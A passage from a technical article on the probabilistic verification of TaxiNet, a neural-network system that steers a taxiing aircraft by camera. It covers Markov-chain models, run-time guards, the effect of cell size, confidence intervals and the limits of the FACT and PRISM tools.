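A longer horizon never lowers the failure probability. No transition leads out of a failure state, so a run that fails within ten moves is still in a failure state after twenty.

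This follows from asking whether the aircraft *ever* leaves the taxiway. Requirements about a single moment behave differently. In *SAVER* (2024), a simulated Cessna starts 5 metres from the centre line with a heading error of 10 degrees and taxis 100 metres at 5 metres per second. At the end, it must be within 1 metre of the line with a probability of at least 0.9. *SAVER* had to widen the tolerance to reach that probability. A longer run might have made the original requirement easier to meet, because the controller would have had more time to remove the initial error.

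To convert a horizon into time and distance, an engineer also needs to know how long a round lasts. With the earlier estimate of about 1.6 seconds per round, N = 30 covers about 46 seconds, in which an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second travels 230 metres. If a round takes half as long, the same probability of 0.213 applies to only 23 seconds.

Păsăreanu and colleagues argue that a short horizon is enough because a separate planning layer divides the route into waypoints, and TaxiNet only steers between consecutive waypoints. Păsăreanu describes the scenario in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* as keeping a straight line for a finite number of steps. The argument holds for a single leg, but a trip from the gate to the runway has many legs, and a short horizon does not cover the risk to passengers over the whole trip.

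The obvious way to get from one leg to a whole trip is to assume that each leg fails with the same probability ε. A trip of *k* legs then fails with probability

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k .$$

This is correct only if every leg starts under the conditions for which ε was computed. Passing a waypoint does not move the aircraft back to the centre line. In the TaxiNet model, an aircraft that starts centred and straight has a probability of 0.176 of failing in some way within its first ten moves. If it survives those, the probability of failing within the next ten is 0.206, because it is often off-centre or pointing the wrong way by then. For twenty moves, the formula with ε = 0.176 gives 0.320, while the chain gives 0.345.

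*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* adds a condition that makes the formula a sound rule. The engineer has to find a set of starting distributions, each of which assigns probabilities to the safe states the aircraft could start in. From any distribution in the set, the aircraft must have a probability of at most ε of failing within one leg, and its distribution at the end of the leg, given that it hasn't failed, must also be in the set. The formula is then an upper limit on the probability of failure over any number of legs. The engineer can also use the rule without restricting the starting distribution, but ε must then be the failure probability from the worst starting state, which the paper warns may be too high to be useful.

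The same study also has an exact method for long trips. For each starting state of a leg, it computes the probability of failing, stored in a vector $b$, and the probability of ending in each safe state, stored in a matrix $A$. The failure vector for two successive legs is then $b_1 + A_1 b_2$, where the second term gives the probability of completing the first leg safely and failing in the second. For 64 successive legs of 20 steps each, PRISM took about 482 seconds to compute the failure probabilities for all starting states by working through the whole trip. Computing $b$ and $A$ for all the taxiing legs took about 80 seconds, after which the engineer could combine them into trips of any length in almost no additional time.

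In the TaxiNet model, each round takes 1.6 seconds, so five minutes of taxiing contain about 187 moves. If 2.3% of the remaining aircraft fail on each move, the probability of failure is close to 99% after five minutes and practically 1 after an hour. Aviation risks are usually expressed per hour, but converting the published chain to an hourly rate would produce an unusable number.

### Rejecting doubtful images

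Păsăreanu and colleagues also analysed a version of the system with a run-time guard, which checks TaxiNet's internal computation on each image and rejects the reading if it looks unreliable. The camera then takes another image. After a set number of rejections in a row, M, the system aborts and hands control to a fail-safe such as the pilot.

The guard consists of rules about the values of individual neurons. The researchers extracted these rules from TaxiNet with a method that Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) present as a complete tool in *Prophecy*. The tool runs the network on many images with known correct answers, records the neuron values in a chosen layer, and labels each image by whether the output was acceptable. A standard algorithm then builds a decision tree that separates the two groups by comparing one neuron at a time with a threshold. Each path through the tree is a list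 of these comparisons, and the tool turns a path into a rule if all the images that reach its end have the same label.

For TaxiNet, an output counted as unacceptable if it was off by more than 1 metre or more than 5 degrees. The paper prints one rule with eight conditions, which begins

$$N_{1,85} \le -0.998 \;\wedge\; N_{2,50} \le 3.31 \;\wedge\; N_{1,84} \le -0.994 \;\wedge\; \dots$$

where $N_{i,j}$ is neuron *j* in the *i*-th of the network's three dense layers (the fully connected layers just before the output). The outputs of these neurons never go below −1, so the first condition picks out images on which neuron 85 is practically switched off. Such comparisons take very little time, because the network computes the neuron values anyway while processing the image. Unlike the rest of the method, however, the guard requires access to TaxiNet's inner workings.

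The team considered ready-made checks, such as testing whether small disturbances of the image change the output. They could not use these because TaxiNet outputs numbers instead of classes and uses an unusual type of neuron, and because they didn't have its training data. Pasareanu suggests that other systems could use robustness checks to guard against deliberately manipulated images, and detectors of unfamiliar images to guard against conditions missing from the training data.

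Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass the check. In the model, each image passes with probability 0.821, whatever the aircraft's true state. The researchers note that a separate pass rate for each state would be more precise. They then build new confusion matrices from only the accepted images and leave the rest of the chain unchanged.

With these matrices, the hand calculation gives a probability of about 0.0043 for exceeding the heading limit within two moves, down from 0.0098, and about 0.0040 for leaving the taxiway within three moves, down from 0.0091. At N = 30, an extrapolation from the first nine moves gives roughly 0.14 for leaving the taxiway, compared with 0.21 without the guard, and roughly 0.13 for exceeding the heading limit, compared with just over 0.25. The proportional reduction for leaving the taxiway is smaller at N = 30 partly because the guard prevents many heading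 failures, and those aircraft then stay in the run long enough to leave the taxiway later.

The guard's drawback is the chance of an abort, which depends heavily on M. If a single rejected image were enough, an aircraft would have only a 0.3% chance of completing 29 rounds without an abort. With M = 3, about 15% of such runs would still abort. With M = 10, ten images in a row must be rejected. The probability of this is 0.179¹⁰ per round, or about 3 in 100 million, and about 1 in a million per run. Păsăreanu and colleagues likewise find that aborts are very rare. All of these figures depend on images being rejected independently of one another, which is doubtful for pictures taken moments apart.

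The model also assumes that repeated images take no time. Its round counter advances only when the aircraft moves, so if images keep failing, the modelled aircraft stands still until one passes, while a real aircraft would keep rolling. With a fast camera, one or two extra images would hardly matter, but ten might, especially if the last accepted command was a wrong turn.

How well the guard would work on new images is hard to judge. The rules separate good from bad outputs perfectly on the images used to find them, because the tool discards any rule that doesn't, but they may not do so on other images. Gopinath and colleagues report that, for a network that recognises handwritten digits, one rule caught half of the misread digits in the images used to find it, with no false alarms. On new images, it caught 30% of the misread digits, and one in five of its alarms was false. In a first trial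 on CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions, the rule for errors caught only 8% of errors on new images, and most of its alarms were false.

These examples show why the images used to mine the rules should be separate from those used to measure the guard, though they are not direct evidence about TaxiNet. If the two sets overlap, the new confusion matrices make the guard look better than it is. The rules also target a different kind of error from the one that matters in the loop. A heading estimate that is 6 degrees off counts as unacceptable even if it falls in the right cell and leads to the right command, while an estimate that is 1 degree off can count as acceptable and still fall in the wrong cell.

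Pasareanu describes another kind of monitor, which doesn't depend on mined rules. The analyst assumes that TaxiNet may report anything and computes which sequences of reports are certain to keep the aircraft safe. During operation, the monitor stops the aircraft as soon as the reports depart from these sequences. This guarantees safety without using probabilities, provided that the model of the controller and the motion is right. But the monitor may stop the aircraft often. The team used PRISM to compute how often this would happen with a more accurate and a less accurate network.

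### Why the values are so high

In the model without a guard, nearly half of all runs fail within what may be less than a minute. For comparison, Scholz (2003), in *Statistical Extreme Value Analysis of JFK Taxiway Centerline Deviations for 747 Aircraft*, analysed measurements of real aircraft steered by human pilots. For about eight months, lasers recorded where the wheels of Boeing 747s passed two stations on each of two straight taxiways at New York's Kennedy airport. The taxiways were 75 feet (23 metres) wide. Several readings would have put an aircraft off the taxiway, but according to a report from the National Academies Press, these came within a very short period, and one of the lasers had gone out of service. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, concluded from these measurements that even larger aircraft could safely use the existing straight taxiways.

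TaxiNet is an experimental network and certainly steers worse than an airline pilot, but much of the difference comes from the probabilistic model's coarse motion rules. Under these rules, one wrong reading can turn the aircraft by about 23 degrees and send it a fifth of the way across the taxiway.

A controller that steers in proportion to the error would react far less. Under the steering rule that Katz and colleagues use for their smaller version of the task, a heading estimate that is 10 degrees off changes the steering angle by 4.4 degrees. At 5 metres per second, this turns the aircraft by about 4.4 degrees per second, or 7 degrees in 1.6 seconds. The camera would probably have taken several more images by then, each giving the controller a chance to correct the mistake.

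Using separate tables for position and heading also raises the computed probability. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* includes a model that uses joint tables and pools the images from all lighting conditions. Over 40 steps, its probability of failing in either way is at most 0.307 if the aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9. The chain with separate tables gives at least 0.57 over the same 40 steps, even when the aircraft is certain to start centred and straight. Both models use the same network, images and cells, so most of the gap probably comes from treating position and heading errors as independent. The paper still advises readers to take its absolute values "with a grain of salt", because the models are high-level abstractions of the real systems.

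The true risk could also be higher than the computed one, because some of the simplifications make the model too optimistic. For example, the model assumes that a "straight" aircraft never drifts, but a heading error of 11 degrees at 5 metres per second would carry it sideways by about a metre every second. An aircraft that taxis only at the worst times of day will also do worse than the averages in the confusion matrices. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore call the result an "average-case" analysis, which can show whether the system behaves safely under typical conditions but does not cover the worst ones.

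Boeing's system was at an early stage, and according to the researchers the company was more interested in trends than in exact probabilities, such as whether a more accurate network would make the whole loop safer and how much the guard would contribute. The crude motion rules matter less for such comparisons because both versions of the model share them. The direction of the guard's effect is therefore more credible than its size, since a loop with smaller turns and more frequent images would itself correct many of the errors that the guard removes.

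## How the choice of cells changes the answer

Păsăreanu and colleagues used five cells for position and three for heading, and left finer cells for future work. Different boundaries could give a different failure probability from the same 11,108 images, because the cells determine how far the modelled aircraft moves in one round, which images share an error rate, and how much of the aircraft's earlier path still affects its next move.

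### Sideways motion within a cell

In the published chain, an aircraft that is in the right cell and keeps pointing right always moves into the far right cell, but the equations of motion also allow it to stay in the right cell or leave the taxiway. At 5 metres per second, an aircraft covers 8 metres in a round of 1.6 seconds, the duration estimated earlier. "Pointing right" includes every heading from 11.66 to 35 degrees, so the aircraft moves sideways between 8 × sin 11.66° = 1.6 metres and 8 × sin 35° = 4.6 metres. It starts between 1.6 and 4.8 metres from the centre line, so it ends between 3.2 metres from the line, which is still in the right cell, and 9.4 metres, which is off the taxiway.

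The published rule agrees with the equations for an aircraft in the middle of its position and heading cells. That aircraft moves from 3.2 to 6.4 metres. Elsewhere in those cells, the rule can move the aircraft too far or not far enough. An aircraft at 1.7 metres with a heading of 12 degrees needs two rounds to reach the far right cell, while the chain puts it there after one. An aircraft at 4.7 metres with a heading of 34 degrees leaves the taxiway in one round, while the chain keeps it on the pavement.

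Methods often use one point to represent a whole cell. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) computes each transition probability from a representative point, and *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) uses the centre of the cell and adds a safety margin, *r*. If *r* is large enough and every path from a cell's centre stays at least *r* inside the limits, then paths from anywhere else in the cell stay inside the limits too. This margin would not work with TaxiNet's cells. It would have to be at least 1.6 metres, because a position can be that far from the centre of its cell. The 8-metre limit would then shrink to 6.4 metres, and an aircraft in the middle of the far right cell would already be at that reduced limit.

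### Error rates averaged over a cell

All positions in a cell share one row of the confusion matrix, which averages over the test images. The chain therefore uses the same probability, 0.339, that TaxiNet reports an aircraft as centred whether it is 1.7 or 4.7 metres to the right of the line. At 1.7 metres, the aircraft is 10 centimetres outside the centre cell, so a small error is enough to produce that report. At 4.7 metres, the error would have to exceed 3.1 metres, more than two and a half times TaxiNet's average error.

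A controller that works well keeps the aircraft near the line, so an aircraft in the right cell is usually in the part nearest the line. TaxiNet probably reports these aircraft as centred more often than the row's probabilities would give, unless the test images cluster near the line in the same way. Because the mix of positions also depends on the controller, a row that is accurate for one controller may be slightly wrong for another.

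The published counts don't show where in a cell each image was taken, but merging neighbouring cells gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose an engineer merges the right and far right cells, and does the same on the left. The outer half of the merged right cell contains 16% of that cell's images, but 24% of its aircraft after three moves in the five-cell chain. On the left, the outer half contains 13% of the images and 4% of the aircraft.

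TaxiNet identifies the correct side more often in the outer halves. Averaging over the aircraft's mix of positions instead of the images' mix would raise its accuracy from 67.6% to 68.4% on the right and lower it from 40.4% to 38.3% on the left. In this example, averaging over the wrong positions changes the error rates by only about one or two percentage points.

### Lost information about the aircraft's path

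Merging the cells has a much larger effect on the motion. Under the rules of the published chain, an aircraft that has just come from the centre is in the inner half of the right side and cannot leave the taxiway on its next move, while an aircraft in the outer half can. Merging puts both aircraft in the same state, "on the right", so the chance of leaving depends on how the aircraft got there, which a Markov chain does not allow.

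John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave a condition, called lumpability, under which a chain is still a Markov chain after its states have been merged into groups. For any two groups $A$ and $B$, all states in $A$ must have the same total probability of moving into $B$:

$$\sum_{j \in B} P(i,j) = \sum_{j \in B} P(i',j) \qquad \text{for all } i, i' \in A .$$

An engineer could safely merge the two failure states of the taxiing chain, because neither leads to any other state. Merging the right and far right cells would not be safe, because an aircraft that points right has probability 0 of leaving the taxiway on its next move from the right cell and 0.172 from the far right cell.

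Adding up the published counts shows what happens if the engineer merges the cells anyway:

| True position | Read as left side | Read as centre | Read as right side | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left side | 1,249 | 1,838 | 4 | 3,091 |
| right side | 4 | 1,270 | 2,659 | 3,933 |

The centre row and the heading table stay the same. But the engineer now has to decide what happens when an aircraft on the right moves further right. The move takes it off the taxiway if it was in the outer half, but the model no longer records which half it was in.

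If every outward move from a side cell counts as an excursion, an aircraft can leave the taxiway in two moves. The probability of turning right by mistake and then holding course is 0.266 × 0.195 = 0.052, and the mirror-image path on the left adds 0.003. The third move contributes another 0.056, which brings the total to 0.111. Other rules give very different totals:

| Outward moves from a side cell that count as excursions | Probability of an excursion within three moves |
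|---|---|
| all | 0.111 |
| half, because half the cell's width is in the outer part | 0.058 |
| 16% on the right and 13% on the left, as in the images | 0.019 |
| none | 0 |
| five-cell chain, for comparison | 0.009 |

No fixed percentage can reproduce the five-cell chain at every step, because the share of outward moves from the right side that lead off the taxiway rises from zero on the second move to about one in seven on the third. An engineer could restore some of the lost information by including the previous cell in the state, but this would make the model larger.

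The value of 0.009 is not the true probability either, because the five cells also merge infinitely many positions and violate the same condition. For example, aircraft at 1.7 metres and 4.7 metres are both in the right cell, but even with the same heading they have different chances of being in the far right cell a moment later.

### Worst-case motion and the size of the cells

An engineer can include every destination the equations allow, rather than choosing one by a rule, and have the model checker compute the probability under the worst choice. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* takes this approach. For each combination of a true cell (a "tile" in the paper) and an estimated one, the program computes the motion from the corners of both and lists every cell within the resulting range.

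Some of the same researchers later wrote *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026), which explains that corners are enough if the motion is linear. For other motion, the engineer also needs a bound on how much it can vary between the corners.

The 2025 study tested the effect of tile size on a simulated task. An agent crosses a square of 12 by 12 units, from (0, 0) towards a waypoint at (10, 10). It succeeds if it comes within 2 units of the waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without hitting the barriers at *x* = 12 and *y* = 12. It knows its own position but has only a noisy estimate of the waypoint's, and it moves at most 0.7 units per step. For four tile sizes, the researchers computed the lowest success probability that the model allows:

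| Tile width | Number of tiles | Guaranteed success probability | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 144 | 0.036 | 7.8 s |
| 0.8 | 225 | 0.067 | 13.8 s |
| 0.75 | 256 | 0.695 | 15.4 s |
| 0.5 | 576 | 0.9998 | 15.4 s |

In four batches of 1,000 simulated runs, the agent always succeeded. A guarantee that it succeeds with probability at least 0.036 is therefore correct, but gives almost no information about the agent.

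Peper and colleagues describe a mechanism that probably explains much of this. The model treats all positions in a tile alike, whether the agent is about to leave or will stay for another step. Because the agent may need more than one step to cross a wide tile, the model has to include the possibility of staying. A worst-case choice can then keep the agent in the same tile for all 100 steps, which counts as a failure because the agent never reaches the waypoint.

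Large tiles also shrink the goal region. If a tile counts as part of the goal only when all of it lies within 2 units of the waypoint, tiles of width 1.0 cover 4 of the circle's 12.6 square units, and tiles of width 0.5 cover 8. Neither mechanism obviously explains why the guarantee jumps from 0.067 to 0.695 when the tile width shrinks by only 0.05, and the study does not discuss the jump.

The study also contains conflicting results for tiles of width 0.5. Its main results give a guaranteed success probability of 0.6909 from (0, 0), and the highest value among the ten listed starting positions is 0.843. The tile-size test gives 0.9998 for the same property and statistical confidence setting. A third value, 0.5837, appears with the simulated batches.

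The noise may have differed between these experiments. The study gives the noise variance as 0.5 throughout in one place and as 0.5 to 4.0 in another, although it describes the two environments as having the same parameters. The starting position may also have differed, since the study does not state one for the tile-size test. A reporting error is possible too, because the checking time is identical for 256 and 576 tiles. It is plausible that smaller tiles generally give higher guarantees, but the individual values are unreliable until someone repeats the test.

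Even with tiles of width 0.5, the model was very cautious. It contained every transition that occurred in real runs, but roughly four in five of its transitions never appeared in them. The study's second example is a simulated car that uses camera images and has to build up momentum to climb a hill. With 1,008 tiles, the model guarantees success with probability 0.9991 from two starting points, but in both the car is already close to the goal and moving towards it at or near top speed. The researchers say it is difficult to keep a model from being too cautious without making it too large.

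The published taxiing chain would be almost useless if it allowed every sideways movement that the equations permit. With the same readings, controller and heading rule, the probability of an excursion within three moves could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.65.

The lower bound is 0 because an aircraft that points right may move only 1.6 metres sideways, which can leave it in the same 3.2-metre cell. In the model's best case, this happens in every round, although a real aircraft could not do it twice in a row. The lower bound therefore stays at 0 for any number of moves.

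The upper bound includes other impossible paths. An aircraft in the centre cell is at most 1.6 metres from the line. A mistaken right turn can carry it another 4.6 metres, to 6.2 metres. If the controller then corrects the heading back to "straight", the aircraft can drift up to another 1.6 metres, to 7.8 metres, which is still on the taxiway. But the model records only that the aircraft entered the far right cell, which extends to 8 metres. A worst-case choice can place the aircraft at the outer edge of that cell, where the slightest drift takes it off the taxiway. This path alone has a probability of 0.266 × 0.802 = 0.213.

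### Error bounds for fine grids

For some systems, mathematicians have worked out how far a model with cells can be from the continuous process it represents. *FAUST²* (2014) describes a program that builds a Markov chain to a chosen accuracy. Over $N$ steps, the computed probability differs from the true one by at most

$$N \, h \, \delta \, V ,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest diameter of any cell and $V$ is the volume of the whole state space, which must be bounded. The constant $h$ limits how quickly the probability density of the next state can change as the present state changes. Halving the cells halves the bound, and doubling the horizon doubles it.

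A simplified taxiing example shows roughly how small the cells must be. Suppose the only variable is the position on a 16-metre-wide taxiway, and each move adds a normally distributed disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Then $h$ is about 0.97 per square metre. With 3.2-metre cells, the error bound for a single step is 0.97 × 3.2 × 16, or about 50, which is useless because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 over 29 moves would require more than 700,000 cells, each about 0.02 millimetres wide. The actual error would probably be small with much larger cells, because the formula uses the worst case at every step.

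Soudjani and Abate, in *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process by Formal Abstractions* (2015), derive bounds on the error in the full distribution of states at each time. These bounds also depend on the motion. In a five-step example, the bound was smaller for a process that multiplies its state by 1.2 at each step than for one that multiplies it by 0.8, even though the first process needed a grid over a larger interval. Taxiing may be a relatively difficult case for such bounds because the controller keeps pulling the aircraft back towards the line, much as multiplying by 0.8 pulls the state towards zero.

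None of these formulas applies directly to the published taxiing chain. They require a smooth probability density for the next position, but in the chain the current cell and the command fully determine the next cell. An engineer would first have to add a realistic model of random disturbances, such as wind or uneven pavement.

For the camera, the engineer would also have to know the greatest rate at which TaxiNet's error probabilities can change as the aircraft moves, which is harder to establish. A confusion matrix contains only one average per cell, and the errors might change abruptly when a skid mark or a taxiway sign comes into view. Estimating the rate would require many images taken at closely spaced positions. Even then, the bound would cover only the error from the grid, not the uncertainty from estimating error rates with a limited number of images.

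### Refining the cells

A more practical approach is to compute an upper and a lower bound with the current cells, make the cells smaller, and repeat until the bounds are close enough. Gracia and Lahijanian set out such a procedure in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) and examine when it is certain to finish. They warn that smaller cells don't always bring the bounds closer together and can make them worse.

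One reason is how the model represents uncertainty. Suppose an aircraft meets a gust from the left with probability 0.5 and a gust from the right otherwise. The left gust pushes it into cell A or B, depending on its exact starting point, and the right gust pushes it into C or D. An interval MDP, in which each transition probability is known only to lie within a range, would assign the range from 0 to 0.5 to each of the four cells. This allows a worst case in which the aircraft goes to A half the time and to B the other half, as though there were never a gust from the right.

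A set-valued MDP avoids this by also requiring that A and B together receive exactly 0.5. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, over a finite horizon, the bounds from such a model approach the true optimal probability as the cells shrink. The proof assumes a bounded probability density and a limit on how quickly the motion can vary. They find no such guarantee for interval MDPs built from the same information about reachable cells, but leave open whether interval MDPs built in other ways could have one.

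Splitting existing cells is also safer than drawing a new grid. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction* (2026) deals with systems in which events happen after random delays, and divides the possible delays into intervals. In one of its examples, narrower intervals do not steadily reduce the error. The researchers suspect that the error would fall steadily if every old boundary were kept, but they have not proved it. In the waypoint test, the grids of width 1.0, 0.8 and 0.75 share few boundaries, so each result comes from a largely new division of the square.

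Peper and colleagues describe counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a way to choose which cells to split. The model checker returns a path that leads to failure, and the engineer works out which part of each cell on that path the real system could have reached. If the reachable part is empty at some point, the path is impossible, and splitting a cell there removes the path from the model.

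In the taxiing example, an aircraft coming from the centre can reach only the part of the far right cell between 4.8 and 6.2 metres. Splitting that cell at 6.2 metres, and splitting the far left cell in the same way, therefore rules out the path through 7.8 metres. With the published error rates for both halves, the upper bound for three moves falls from 0.65 to 0.38.

The lower bound remains 0 until the cells are narrower than about 1.6 metres, because only then does an aircraft pointing right have to leave its cell in every round. But smaller cells leave fewer images for each row of the confusion matrix. Halving every position and heading cell would give 60 states with an average of 185 images each. The 398 images from the far left cell would be divided among 12 states, or about 33 each.

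If there are too few images for separate rows, the engineer can keep a shared row and widen its probability ranges to cover the variation inside the cell. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) names two sources for such ranges, statistical confidence bounds and limits on how quickly the system's behaviour can change.

How tight the bounds must be depends on the decision. Gracia and Lahijanian consider a safety probability between 0.90 and 1.0 too imprecise to put an autonomous car on the road. If the images or computing time run out before the gap is small enough, the engineer should publish both bounds, along with the cell boundaries and the horizon. For the taxiing chain with its outer cells split, the bounds on the probability of an excursion within three moves would be 0 and 0.38. The published rules give 0.009, which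 is the probability for an aircraft that is always in the middle of its cell.

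## Allowing for limited test data with probability intervals

Every probability in the taxiing chain is estimated from a limited number of test images, so it would be slightly uncertain even if the cells were ideal. The cells at the edge of the taxiway have the fewest images. Boeing's test set contains 4,084 from the centre cell, but only 398 from the far left cell and 629 from the far right one. In the model, an aircraft can leave the taxiway only from these two outer cells.

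### How far a measured error rate can be from the true one

TaxiNet placed 101 of the 398 far left images (25.4%) in the correct cell. Another 398 images from the same cell would probably have given a slightly different percentage. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many test sets, captures the true probability at least 95% of the time.

The Clopper–Pearson method computes such intervals for counts. Suppose TaxiNet gives a certain reading for $k$ of $n$ images, and let $\delta$ be the accepted chance of error, here 0.05. The upper limit $u$ is the probability at which $k$ or fewer such readings would have had a chance of only $\delta/2$. The lower limit $\ell$ is the probability at which $k$ or more would have had that chance:

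$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i}=\frac{\delta}{2},\qquad \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\ell^i(1-\ell)^{n-i}=\frac{\delta}{2}.$$

For an outcome seen in 101 of 398 images, the interval runs from about 21% to 30%. For the centre cell, where TaxiNet was right 3,440 times out of 4,084, it runs from 83% to 85%. An engineer needs about four times as many images to halve the width of an interval.

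The same reasoning applies to errors that never occurred in the test. TaxiNet classified none of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left as "pointing right". If the true probability of this error is $u$, the chance of seeing none in 2,101 images is $(1-u)^{2101}$. This falls to 5% at $u = 0.0014$, so the upper limit is 0.14%, roughly 3 divided by the number of images. The two-sided formula above gives 0.18% because it allows only a 2.5% chance of missing the true value at each end. TaxiNet also never classified a far left aircraft as being on the right side, but the upper limit for that error is 0.75% because there were only 398 images.

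The published chain sets all these probabilities to zero. Changing the heading error probability from zero to 0.14% makes an aircraft that is left of the line and pointing left about fifteen times as likely to turn further left. But the probability of exceeding the heading limit within two moves rises by only about 0.0001, from 0.0098, because nearly all such failures happen on the right.

With a much better network, errors that never appeared in the test could make up most of the remaining risk. An engineer would need about three million error-free images to show, by counting alone, that the probability of an error is below one in a million. Fewer images are enough if the loop fails only after several errors in a row. Three independent errors with a probability of at most 1% each have a joint probability of at most one in a million, and about 300 error-free images are enough to support each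 1% limit. But it is doubtful that errors in consecutive images are independent.

### Which images matter most

The usual way to leave the taxiway within three moves is to turn right by mistake and then hold course twice. This path has a probability of 0.0091, which depends on five rows of the two confusion matrices. The following table, calculated from the published counts, shows how much sampling error in each row can change the result at 95% confidence.

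| Row | Images | Change in the excursion probability |
|---|---|---|
| heading: straight | 7,035 | ±3% |
| heading: pointing right | 1,972 | ±11% |
| position: centre | 4,084 | ±1% |
| position: right | 3,304 | ±2% |
| position: far right | 629 | ±5% |
| all five together | | ±13% |

The far right cell has the fewest images of the five, but the row for aircraft pointing right adds about twice as much uncertainty. The calculation uses that row twice, for the decisions in the right and far right cells. Much of the uncertainty comes from the fairly rare reading "pointing left", which TaxiNet gave for only 211 of the 1,972 images. Adding 629 images of aircraft pointing right would narrow the result more than doubling the number of images from the far right cell would.

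*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) presents VERACITY, a tool based on this kind of reasoning. It repeatedly chooses which part of a system to test next, based on how strongly the final result depends on that part and how much the test costs. In the paper's example, a web server must handle at least 92% of requests successfully. If the 99% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 76% to 98%, the engineer can't tell whether the server meets the requirement and has to collect more data.

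With all five rows combined, the interval for the probability of an excursion within three moves is about 0.008 to 0.010. This is much narrower than the range of 0 to 0.38 obtained by allowing every sideways movement with the outer cells split. Over this short horizon, the limited number of images adds much less uncertainty than the crude motion rules. The interval would be wider if many of the images were near-copies.

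### From counts to an interval for the failure probability

Păsăreanu and colleagues used the program FACT to calculate intervals for their failure probabilities. FACT is based on a method from Calinescu, Ghezzi and Johnson's *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties* (2015). According to the University of York's *The FACT Confidence Interval Synthesiser*, an engineer gives FACT a Markov chain with unknown probabilities, a question in PCTL, the desired confidence levels and the observed counts.

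The chain is parametric, meaning that it has symbols in place of the uncertain numbers. The model checker then returns a formula instead of a single probability. For two moves, this formula is short enough to derive by hand. Let $p_C$ and $p_L$ be the probabilities that TaxiNet places a centred aircraft in the centre and left cells, and let $r_C$ and $r_L$ be the same for an aircraft in the right cell. Let $x_S$ and $x_L$ be the probabilities that it reads a straight aircraft as straight and as pointing left, and let $z_S$ and $z_L$ be the same for an aircraft pointing right. The probability of exceeding the heading limit with two right turns is

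$$\bigl[p_C x_L + p_L(x_S+x_L)\bigr]\,\bigl[r_C z_L + r_L(z_S+z_L)\bigr].$$

The first bracket, 0.266, is the probability of a mistaken right turn from the centre line. The second, 0.037, is the probability of turning right again. Two left turns in a row would add a similar term, but it is smaller than 0.00001.

FACT next computes an interval for each symbol and searches for the lowest and highest values the formula can take within those intervals. The intervals must be simultaneous, meaning that all of them contain their true values at once with the stated confidence. Separate 95% intervals do not achieve this, because each has its own chance of missing its true value.

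A simple solution is the union bound. The chance that at least one interval misses the true probability is at most the sum of each interval's chance of missing. The five rows in the table above contain sixteen readings that occurred at least once, so an engineer can divide the 5% error level by sixteen and compute each interval with an error level of about 0.3%.

This approach puts the probability of an excursion within three moves at roughly 0.006 to 0.013. This range is wider than the earlier 0.008 to 0.010 because the approach allows every probability to be at its worst limit at once, although independent sampling errors would partly cancel out. According to ProVerB, an online catalogue of verification tools, FACT then tries alternative intervals that may narrow the result.

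### Where FACT reached its limits

Păsăreanu and colleagues could not get results beyond N = 4 (three moves of the aircraft) with a time limit of two hours per query. With fixed probabilities, PRISM had handled 29 moves almost instantly. The formula gets much longer with every move, and its minimum and maximum get harder to find. A newer program, fPMC, was meant to handle larger models, but they found it was not yet mature enough for theirs.

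To reach even N = 4, the researchers had to leave out every reading that had not occurred in the test. With those readings included, FACT could compute only the probability of exceeding the heading limit at N = 3, without the run-time guard. That took 141 seconds, compared with 6 seconds without them. The two sets of intervals were nearly the same, which agrees with the increase of about 0.0001 calculated above. This comparison covers only two moves, so it is weak evidence about longer runs. The researchers suggest that formal proofs about the network could show that some of these readings are impossible. The engineer could then leave them out safely.

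FACT also gave odd results for very small probabilities. With the guard, the chance that the system aborts after too many rejected images is around one in a million. FACT's intervals for this probability did not consistently widen as the confidence level rose, as they should. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that FACT's optimiser cannot handle such small numbers. They also point out that the results may still be valid, because the intervals at lower confidence levels may be wider than necessary. In that case, an engineer could use the narrower 99% interval in place of a wider 95% one, but neither can be trusted if the optimiser is inaccurate.

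The intervals for the system without a guard may contain another error. In the confusion matrix, TaxiNet misplaces centred aircraft to the left 40 times and to the right 604 times, but the parametric code swaps these counts. If the researchers ran the code as printed, FACT used an excursion probability of about 0.014 within three moves instead of 0.009. The code for the system with a guard has the counts in the right order, so the swap would exaggerate the guard's benefit in the comparison of intervals. It doesn't affect the PRISM results.

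The researchers report narrower intervals with the guard, even though it leaves only 9,125 images for the confusion matrices. The width of an interval depends on the failure probability as well as the amount of data, and the guard lowers that probability.

### Putting the intervals into the model

An interval MDP avoids the long formula because the model checker works directly with the ranges, looking for the worst or best probabilities within them at every step.

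Suppose that, from the edge of the taxiway, the aircraft in the three-state example returns to the centre with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, stays at the edge with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, and leaves the taxiway with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2. To find the worst case, the checker first assigns each destination its minimum probability. These minimums add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.35 to distribute. The checker adds as much of this as possible to the worst destination, "off", which reaches its limit of 0.2. The rest goes to "edge", which reaches 0.4, and "centre" stays at 0.4. If the row for the centre remains 0.9 and 0.1, an aircraft that starts at the centre has a probability of at most 0.227 of leaving the taxiway within ten steps. In the best case, the probability is 0.057.

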